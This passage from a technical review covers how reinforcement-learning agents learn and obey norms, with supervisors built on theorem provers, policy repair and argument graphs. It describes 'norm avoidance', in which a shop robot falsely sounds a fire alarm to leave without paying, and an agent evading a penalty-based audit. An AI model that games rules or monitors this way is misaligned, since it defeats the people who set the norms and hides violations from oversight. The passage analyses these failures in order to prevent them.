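1. If the demonstrators always took the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there.
2. If they took different actions in the state, all of those actions are permitted.
3. Any action that nobody took is forbidden.

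A Q-learning agent then learns the task, choosing an action only where several are permitted. In the first test, it had to walk to the shopping baskets in a simulated supermarket. The program received 1,000 demonstrations and found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant squares. The agent reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

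Scheutz and Little also tried maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on this task, and it took about 50 hours. It recovered a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and a penalty of 1 per step. The demonstrator had also trained with a penalty of 50 for each norm violation, but Scheutz and Little mention no such penalty in the recovered reward.

The comparison of learning speeds leaves out the work of producing the demonstrations. The demonstrator was itself a Q-learning agent, trained for 2,500 episodes with feedback from hand-written monitors when it broke a norm. The experiment therefore shows that one agent can learn compliant behaviour from another, but people still had to write the norms first.

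Most of the 278 "obligations" also specify only which way to walk, though a customer who goes round a shelf the other way breaks no rule of the shop. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action may look obligatory just because it is the best one. The agent must take the obligatory action, so these rules are hard constraints, and they give no guidance outside the demonstrated states. If another customer pushed the robot onto a square that no demonstrator had visited, every action there would be forbidden.

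A second algorithm searches for more general duties. It finds the positions that all the demonstrations pass through and compares the facts that hold at one shared position with those at the next. If a fact has changed, the algorithm generates a candidate duty for the agent to bring about that change at some point.

Scheutz and Little applied this to two shopping trips with different lists. Both shoppers picked up a basket at the same place, so the program proposed a duty to have a basket. At the next shared position where something had changed, one shopper had chicken and the other had lettuce, so the program proposed a duty to have something in the basket. It then proposed duties to pay and to leave.

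Moving from chicken and lettuce to "something in the basket" is the kind of generalisation the battery robot needs. It worked because the list of facts already included whether the basket was empty. If the list had contained only "has chicken" and "has lettuce", the two trips would have shared no change at that point.

The result is also too broad. Both shoppers bought something, so the program could not learn that the duty to pay depends on taking goods. It produced something close to the last rule in the table, which a customer who only looks around would break.

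### Learning from what experts avoid

*Symplex* gets more out of compliant behaviour by comparing it with what a self-interested agent would do. It extends inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers constraints from demonstrations and leaves the task reward as it is. Deane and Ray combine a deep Q-learner with ACUITY, a program that finds logical rules from examples. The two take turns:

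1. The Q-learner finds a good policy for its task.
2. The system looks for an action that this policy recommends but that no expert took in that state.
3. ACUITY generalises from this action to a logical rule about what is invalid.
4. The system penalises every action that the rule covers, and the Q-learner trains again.

In the shop, the Q-learner would soon find that its best action at the door with an unpaid battery is to leave. No customer does this, although it would save them time and money, so there is probably a norm against it. The system can thus infer a prohibition without seeing anyone break it. The inference fails if customers avoid an action for some other reason, such as not knowing about a shortcut. ACUITY must also determine whether the rule applies only to batteries or to goods in general. A person can help by rejecting a proposed rule or supplying an informative example.

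Deane and Ray tried the system in a traffic simulator, where it learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. They then added experts who left the road to avoid a pothole. The system learned a new rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the rule about staying on the road, so the car drove around the pothole. A car with a hard constraint could not get past it.

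The norms are defeasible in that a later rule can override an earlier one. But leaving the road still incurs a penalty, so the detour counts as a violation worth committing rather than a permitted exception. Newer rules also get larger penalties, so the ranking depends on the order of learning. If a shop robot first learned not to bump into customers and later learned to keep to the marked aisles, it might bump into someone to avoid crossing a line. Deane and Ray present a case study without success rates or a numerical comparison with other methods, so it is unclear how often the system finds the right rule.

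### Reasons and exceptions as a graph

Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA addresses a narrower problem. Once a person or another method has identified a norm, ARIA looks for the reasons that make it apply or not. It takes a table of past cases, each with a list of features and a yes-or-no decision, and produces a graph of arguments in which some attack others.

In an invented graph for the shop, the conclusion is "must pay". A default objection attacks the conclusion, "holds goods" attacks the default objection, "free sample" attacks "holds goods", and "second sample today" attacks "free sample". To decide a case, a program first removes the arguments that are not true of that case. It then accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

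| Case | Arguments accepted | Must the customer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds nothing | Default objection | No |
| Holds a battery | Holds goods, must pay | Yes |
| Holds a free sample | Free sample, default objection | No |
| Holds a second free sample | Second sample, holds goods, must pay | Yes |

The graph can therefore represent an exception and an exception to that exception. ARIA starts with only the conclusion and searches through graphs that differ by one attack. It ranks graphs by fewest wrong decisions, then by fewest attacks.

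Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on six public datasets. Each method learned from 70% of the cases and made predictions for the rest. The table gives average accuracy over 10 runs.

| Dataset | Cases | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8% | 79.3% |
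| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA averages 91.5% and the support vector machine 89.5%, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, the support vector machine averages about 95.9% and ARIA about 93.9%. That is a small loss in exchange for a readable graph, but none of these datasets concerns norms.

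A further test comes closer, using 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Alcaraz trained the standard version of ARIA and a version in which arguments can also support each other. Both were 98.4% accurate on the same test cases, but their graphs differ. In the standard graph, the number of children affects whether crossing legally is decisive, while in the other graph nothing can override it. The graphs thus describe different norms, and their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, much as the battery purchases gave no basis for choosing between the rules for the shop.

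The cases also record what people chose, which may differ from what they believed the car was obliged to do. These tests involve only classification, although the rest of Alcaraz's system uses such graphs to judge a reinforcement learner.

### Where the categories come from

These systems all use categories they are given rather than creating their own. Scheutz and Little's second algorithm selects from a list of facts, ARIA from the columns of a table, and ACUITY from predicates such as "on the road" and "before a pothole". Finding the pothole rule is much easier once someone has decided to include a predicate for potholes. A designer makes the same kind of decision when writing Tomic and colleagues' groundings by hand.

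Neufeld and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real problems, but say that a separate technique, such as object detection from images, could supply the labels. Researchers can then study compliance and recognition separately. This division is reasonable because an automaton works the same way wherever its labels come from.

The reply works better for physical categories than for institutional ones. An object detector can recognise a battery, but determining whether someone has paid for it requires a record of payments and a constitutive norm about what counts as paying.

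Tan and colleagues measured how well a robot can estimate who owns an object. Their program guesses the owner from the object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. After learning who owned half of the blocks in a simulation, it was about 90% accurate on the other half. The simulation placed each owner's blocks close together, which made this easier.

When the ownership labels were only 40% to 80% certain, the accuracy of the learned rules also fell, from 99.5% to 88.9%, even though the program had the permissions for every block.

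A correction can be ambiguous. If a person stops the robot from throwing away an object it had classified as unowned, either the object has an owner or there is another norm the robot has not learned. As a rule of thumb, Tan and colleagues' program searches for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions conflict with the current ones, and otherwise revises its estimate of who owns the object.

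Large pretrained models are another possible source of labels and judgements. Scheutz and Little suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar state could consult one on whether the state violates a norm. The model's error rate alone would not predict how often the trained agent breaks norms, because training can cancel some errors and amplify others.

### How a labelling error becomes a violation

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the robot learns to pay if the penalty for leaving without paying exceeds about 0.096. If the detector misses 20% of thefts at random, the expected penalty is 20% smaller, so the threshold rises to about 0.12. A designer can correct for random misses by raising the penalty.

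Systematic misses are worse. Suppose the detector never sees a battery that the robot carries behind a box. During random exploration, the robot eventually leaves the shop this way and receives the full reward with no penalty. This raises the Q-values of the actions that led there, so the robot repeats them more often. If carrying the battery behind the box adds fewer steps than the detour to the till, leaving this way becomes the best policy, however large the penalty, and the violation count stays at zero.

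Labelling errors can also corrupt a norm before the robot starts training. Suppose a program applies Scheutz and Little's first algorithm to states that record payment, and the detector misses 1% of payments. When it misses one, the customer appears to stand at the till with unpaid goods and then walk to the door. After one such visit, the program treats walking away without paying as permitted, and a robot rewarded for saving time will choose it. With 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that the detector misses no payments is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

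ARIA can make a similar mistake because its scoring formula treats one wrong decision as worse than any number of extra attacks. If the customer whose payment the detector missed was the only one with an umbrella, the search may add "has an umbrella" as a reason not to pay.

A program could filter out isolated errors by requiring several examples before it accepts an exception, but it would also reject some rare but real exceptions, such as a manager who may take items without paying. This requirement would not help if the detector missed every wireless transfer. The demonstrations would then contain many customers who hold up a phone at the till and leave with goods labelled as unpaid, and the rule that best fits this data would be that people with phones do not have to pay.

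## Symbolic reasoners that judge the learner, and agents that avoid norms, 2021–2026

Even with the right norms and correct labels, a program must still work out what the norms together require in each situation. With automata, the designer does much of this by hand, because each formula must already account for exceptions and for what counts as paying. The alternative is to keep the norms in their abstract wording in a separate program that reasons about them while the agent acts or learns.

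### A supervisor between the policy and its actions

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) attached such a program to a trained agent. Before each step, the agent sends the supervisor its current state and a list of possible actions. The supervisor translates the state into facts and the norms into rules, and passes both to the theorem prover SPINdle. The supervisor then removes the forbidden actions from the list, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Since the norms are not part of the policy, a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

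The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Constitutive rules derive what is the case, and regulative rules derive what ought to be the case. Each rule also has one of three strengths:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establishes one, which makes it suitable for permissions.

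A ranking settles conflicts between rules. To derive an obligation, the prover must find a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. The prover then checks that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a higher-ranked rule.

### Working through an exception

Suppose a robot in a shop considers tearing a packet. The shop has four invented rules, where the subscript C marks a constitutive rule and O a regulative one:

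- tear →C open (tearing a packet counts as opening it)
- ⇒O ¬open (customers ought not to open packets)
- tester ⇝O open (customers may open testers)
- last ⇒O ¬open (the last tester ought to stay closed), which outranks the permission

A later version of the supervisor, from 2024, detects a violation when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. For an ordinary packet, the reasoning is as follows:

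1. The program adds "tear" to the facts, and the constitutive rule yields "open".
2. The general prohibition supports "not open". The only opposing rule is the permission, which does not apply because the packet is not a tester. The prover concludes that the packet ought to stay closed.
3. The prover cannot derive that the packet is closed, so tearing it is a violation.

If the packet is a tester, the permission applies and no applicable rule outranks it. The prover can no longer derive the obligation, so tearing is allowed. If the packet is also the last tester, the fourth rule defeats the permission and tearing is a violation again.

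The permission does not oblige the robot to open a tester. To create that obligation, the designer would need a defeasible rule in favour of opening that outranks the prohibition. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain this with a similar example in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*.

### Filtering actions in Pac-Man

The 2021 supervisor was tested on Pac-Man, with norms against eating ghosts. The agent can only move in four directions or stop, so constitutive norms have to connect these moves to eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is vulnerable and could be in the square to the north after the move. Because ghosts move unpredictably, the supervisor forbids any move that could reasonably lead to a violation.

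The table gives results for 100 games per test. All four tests used a policy that had learned to eat ghosts.

| Norms applied by the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, and avoid dangerous spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

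The supervisor prevented nearly all violations without making the agent lose more often. The lower scores are largely unavoidable, since each ghost is worth 200 points.

The "dangerous spots" in the last row are four places in the maze where Pac-Man might have no compliant move. Neufeld and colleagues identified them from the reports that the supervisor saves of every violation, then added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near.

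If every available action violates a norm, the supervisor selects the least bad one. It assumes in turn that each action is obligatory, subtracts the number of rules that are overridden from the number that apply, and chooses the action with the highest result. Neufeld and colleagues credit the idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The count treats all rules as equally important, so a robot would break one serious norm to avoid breaking two trivial ones.

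A filter also acts too late to help the agent plan. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads to a private road. The filter stops the car at the entrance, but a car that had planned for the norm would have taken another route. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, adds that if the road leading there is one-way, the car has no legal move left.

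### Penalties from a theorem prover

The 2022 method also uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever it takes an action that the prover classifies as forbidden. The agent learns separate Q-values for the task and for compliance, and combines them either by a weighted sum, as in the earlier section on penalties, or by giving compliance strict priority over the task.

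The norm in the main test, that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent, was more abstract than a ban on eating ghosts. The reasoner needs two constitutive norms to connect eating a blue ghost to this obligation: eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. The maze had only 5 by 3 squares, with one ghost and one power pellet. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

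| Training | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Task reward and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and strict priority gave identical results. The filter alone prevented every violation but made the agent play very badly, probably because its policy still relied on eating ghosts, which it could no longer do. With penalties alone, the agent still committed a violation in about one game in seven. Adding the filter removed almost all of these violations, so a compliant move must usually have been available that the trained agent had failed to choose.

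The paper also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's compliance value and leaves their order unchanged. The designer still has to balance compliance with the task. With a weighted sum, this means deriving a sufficient weight. If compliance has strict priority instead, the agent may neglect the task. In a larger maze with two ghosts, one such agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate anything.

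In the larger maze, the learner's state abstraction also missed a distinction that the reasoner made. The designer added a permission to eat blue ghosts, so that only orange ones were forbidden. A filtered agent followed the change at once, eating 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The reasoner applied the exception correctly in training too, but an agent trained with the new penalties still avoided both kinds of ghost because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After the designer gave it a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game, and its average score rose from 1,226 to 1,424.

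### Several ways to comply

Until 2024, the supervisor treated an action as a violation only if the prover could derive that that specific action was forbidden. The designer therefore had to translate constitutive norms into rules that passed prohibitions from general actions to specific ones, so that the prover could derive a prohibition on tearing packets from a prohibition on opening them.

The translation fails for obligations. Suppose the robot ought to pay, and both cash and a wireless transfer count as paying. The downward translation turns this into two obligations, one to hand over cash and one to make a transfer. Since the robot can take only one action at a time, meeting either obligation violates the other, although either action would be enough. Neufeld describes the same conflict for the travelling merchant, who could negotiate with bandits either by unloading goods or by singing.

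The 2024 definition avoids the conflict because the prover reasons upwards from the chosen action. If the robot makes a transfer or hands over cash, the prover derives that the robot has paid, so the obligation is met.

With upward reasoning, the designer must state an exception in the same abstract terms as the prohibition. Suppose the shop's permission says that customers may tear testers, instead of saying that they may open them. Under the old translation, this permission blocks the derived prohibition on tearing. Under the new definition, there is no prohibition on tearing to block, so the prover still derives that the packet ought to stay closed.

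Neufeld also improved how the agent chooses between violations. The test used the merchant's earlier norms, to stay out of dangerous areas and to unload if attacked in one. The 2022 method gave the merchant the same penalty whether it unloaded or fought, because either way it was already in a dangerous area. It therefore fought, which was more profitable. The 2024 method chooses an action in three stages:

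1. It keeps the actions with the best long-term compliance value.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms at the current step.
3. Among the rest, it chooses the action with the highest task value.

With this method, the merchant unloaded. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also entered one it could have avoided, because the detour would have forced it through two more.

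The proof behind the method shows only that the policy minimises the expected discounted number of steps with a violation, so a step that breaks three norms counts the same as a step that breaks one. The violation count only breaks ties between actions with equal compliance values. If small learning errors make the compliance value of fighting slightly higher than that of unloading, the merchant fights regardless of the count.

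### Checking each kind of situation once

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld uses a "normative filter", a table that the program fills in before training. The prover's result depends only on the labels and the action, so the program runs the prover once for each combination and stores the number of violations.

The table groups states that have the same labels, which makes it a state abstraction. This grouping does not cause the supervisor to miss violations, because the prover would return the same verdict for every state in a group. The learner can still use the full state to navigate.

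Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. The table cut the time for 500 training episodes from about 733 milliseconds to 3, so it had saved more time than it took to build after roughly 330 episodes. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional proposition. With 20 relevant propositions and 5 actions, the program would have to run the prover more than 5 million times, unless the designer could rule out combinations that never occur.

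The supervisor also judges one state and action at a time, and Neufeld acknowledges that it cannot handle temporal obligations. It can apply "do not leave with unpaid goods" only if a label records whether the robot has paid. A designer could get this label by running an automaton alongside the prover and adding the automaton's state to the facts.

### Repairing a trained policy

Adam and Eiter (2025) proposed "policy fixes", a method between filtering single actions and retraining the agent. As Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe it, a policy fix changes as few of a trained policy's decisions as possible to make it comply. The method treats finding these changes as a planning problem in answer-set programming, in which a designer writes rules and constraints and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them.

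In the shop, an abstract model might contain only the shelf, the till, the door and the street, the moves between them, and whether the robot has paid. If the trained policy takes the robot from the shelf to the door and out without paying, a solver could replace the decision at the shelf with "go to the till" and add a payment. The original policy would then take the robot to the door. A filter would intervene only at the door, where the robot might get stuck.

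The approach needs an abstract model of the environment, and the quality of that model limits the quality of the repair. If the model omits that the till may be closed, the repaired policy may send the robot to wait there. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extended policy fixes to deep reinforcement learning, but their version also needs an abstract model.

Both versions handle only maintenance obligations, which require something to remain true until a deadline. This may exclude fewer norms than it appears to, because a designer can reword some achievement obligations as maintenance obligations. For example, "pay between picking up goods and exiting" can become "from picking up goods until paying, stay inside". Both wordings have the same violation formula, given earlier for leaving without paying.

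The rewording works well here because the robot controls when it leaves. It is less natural for "pay before the shop closes", which would become "until you pay, the shop stays open". The robot cannot keep the shop open, so the planner would have to look far enough ahead to make the robot pay in time.

### Stakeholders with different reasons

The supervisor applies a single set of norms, but the people affected by a robot may disagree about when a norm applies. Alcaraz addresses this in π-NoCCHIO, a system named after Pinocchio, with π standing for the policy and "No" for "normative". It builds on three earlier systems:

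- **Jiminy**, by Liao and colleagues, considers the arguments and preferences of stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement, to determine what an agent may do. It can also resolve dilemmas in which no action complies with every norm.
- **AJAR**, by Alcaraz and colleagues, is the framework whose trade-off between moral judgements and task reward Alcaraz later criticised as unsuitable for norms.
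- **Norm-guided reinforcement learning** is the method with the theorem prover described above.

In π-NoCCHIO, advisors represent the stakeholders and supply arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. The arguments form a graph, which a program evaluates to reach a judgement. Each norm can have its own graph. Alcaraz's examples include prohibitions on speeding and on stopping on the road.

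In an invented example, the shop prohibits opening packets. The shopkeeper's advisor argues that the prohibition applies because the goods have not been paid for. The user's advisor attacks this argument because the packet is a tester. The manufacturer's advisor attacks the user's argument because the packet contains a damaged battery that is dangerous to touch. Evaluating this graph in the same way as the earlier one about free samples restores the shopkeeper's argument, so the prohibition applies. If the battery is undamaged, the manufacturer's argument is removed from the graph and the robot may open the packet.

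The outcome is the same as in the earlier example with the last tester, but the graph also records whose reason decided the case. Someone still has to supply the arguments and attacks, though Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA can extract them from past decisions, with the limits described in the previous section.

### Compliance first, within a tolerance

The judgements become feedback for the learner, which then chooses actions by a rule that Alcaraz calls δ-lexicographic selection. The rule puts compliance first but ignores very small differences in compliance, those within a tolerance δ. The following invented values show why the tolerance helps. A robot's goal is to reach the till, and it ought not to bump into customers.

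| Action | Compliance value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Drive fast | −0.30 | 0.75 |

Under strict priority, the robot stands still forever, like Pac-Man in the larger maze. With a tolerance of 0.05, standing still and driving slowly count as equally compliant, so the robot drives slowly. Driving fast is still excluded. The tolerance would also help the merchant, because a tiny error in its compliance values would no longer prevent a tie.

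But the tolerance applies to every decision, so small concessions can add up. If the compliance values are accurate, the total loss can reach δ/(1 − γ). With a δ of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 5, the same as five immediate violations with a penalty of 1 each. A designer who wants to limit violations over a whole visit would need a tolerance much smaller than that limit, or a separate check on the total.

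Alcaraz evaluated π-NoCCHIO in four versions of Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and takes them to a destination. In three of the versions, he trained agents both with strict priority and with the tolerance, and tracked their rewards and violations throughout training. Both measures are needed to judge the tolerance, because an increase in reward could come from ignoring negligible differences in compliance or from accepting real violations.

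### Escaping a norm without violating it

While developing π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz identified a problem he calls norm avoidance. An agent can learn to bring about the exception to a norm instead of complying with it. He compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend.

Suppose customers ought to pay before leaving, except when the fire alarm sounds, because nobody should have to queue during a fire. No norm mentions the alarm button next to the door. The robot takes a battery, presses the button and leaves without paying. The prover finds that the exception applies and reports no violation.

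In the earlier invented numbers, stealing takes 20 steps and an honest purchase takes 30. If pressing the button takes two extra steps, the robot leaves after 22, for a return of 0.99²², or about 0.80, compared with about 0.74 for the honest purchase. A larger penalty for theft makes no difference, because the robot never receives it. Giving compliance priority does not help either, because the purchase and the false alarm are equally compliant. The robot therefore chooses by task value and presses the button.

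Using an exception is not wrong in itself, so a designer needs a way to distinguish avoidance from legitimate use. Alcaraz's tests of possible remedies vary three features of the environment:

- whether the agent or something external defeats the norm
- whether the agent has a fully compliant path to its goal
- whether it also has a second goal that forces it through a state in which the norm is defeated

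The table applies these features to the shop.

| What happens | Who triggers the exception? | Can the robot pay? | Does it have another reason to sound the alarm? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves without paying, and there is no alarm | Nobody | Yes | No | Violation |
| Someone else sounds the alarm, and the robot leaves | Someone else | Yes | No | Legitimate use |
| The robot sounds the alarm to skip the till | The robot | Yes | No | Avoidance |
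| The robot sees smoke, sounds the alarm as part of its job, and leaves | The robot | Yes | Yes | Legitimate use |
| The till is broken, and the robot sounds the alarm to get out with the battery | The robot | No | No | Avoidance, though harder to prevent |

The third and fourth cases show why a simple remedy can fail. Penalising the robot whenever it triggers an exception would discourage it from reporting a fire. Ignoring exceptions that the robot triggered itself would be worse, because a robot that had reported a fire would then have to stop at the till on its way out.

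Another possibility is to compare the robot with one that has the same tasks but no norm about payment. Without the norm, a robot whose only task is to get the battery has no use for the alarm and walks straight out. A robot that also has to report fires still sounds the alarm when it sees smoke. So if a behaviour triggers an exception and appears only after the norm is introduced, it is a sign of avoidance.

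This comparison requires training a second policy without the norm, and the two policies may differ for unrelated reasons, particularly when several routes are equally good. It would also flag some reasonable behaviour, so someone still has to specify what each exception is for. For example, if a shop waives payment for customers who bring a coupon, a robot might collect a coupon only because of the norm, but the shop may have issued coupons for that purpose.

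### Whether finer categories would help

The false alarm works because the exception refers to an abstract category, "emergency", and the labelling function treats a sounding alarm as an emergency. Many events produce that label, including a real fire, a wiring fault and a robot pressing the button. Treating them alike makes the norm easy to apply in any shop with an alarm, but discards the difference that matters to the shopkeeper.

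Even so, the abstraction passes the earlier test for safe merging, because the shop's norm, as worded, allows leaving without paying after either a real fire or a false alarm. The fault is in the norm's wording, so giving the learner more detailed inputs would not correct it.

A designer could limit the exception to alarms that the robot did not set off. The label would then have to record who pressed the button, which requires another sensor and some memory. The robot might still learn to ask a customer to press it, or to hold something hot under a smoke detector. It would also have to pay after reporting a real fire, unless the designer added another exception. Each refinement closes a known loophole but can open others, and makes the norm harder to transfer to a new shop.

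Sometimes the category needs to be broader instead. Suppose the duty to pay begins when the robot picks something up. A robot that pushes the battery out of the door with its wheels then owes nothing. The designer needs a wider category, "take", with constitutive norms under which carrying, pushing and throwing all count as taking.

Pac-Man contains a similar gap. The 2021 supervisor forbids moving into a ghost only if the ghost is already vulnerable. If Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and a ghost in the same step, it eats the ghost, but the prohibition did not apply when it chose the move. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that its action is unethical. If the same supervisor assigned penalties, the move would earn 200 points without a penalty. In the 2022 tests in the small maze, the best agents did this only once in 1,000 games,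 by accident, perhaps because the ghost's random movement made the timing hard to learn.

Finer categories work best when the missing distinction is a fact that a sensor or record can establish, such as who pressed the button. They work less well when the distinction depends on why the robot did something, because it can make the same movements to carry out a rescue or to create an excuse.

A practical advantage of a symbolic reasoner is that a designer can record how it reached each verdict. A count of violations would show nothing wrong with the robot that sounds the alarm, but SPINdle can log which rules applied and which were overridden, so a program could count how often each exception excused the robot. If the alarm excuses one human customer in 10,000 but excuses the robot on every visit, the designer has good reason to investigate. This count is probably better suited to auditing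 than to training, because a robot penalized for using the exception too often could learn to sound the alarm just rarely enough to escape the penalty.
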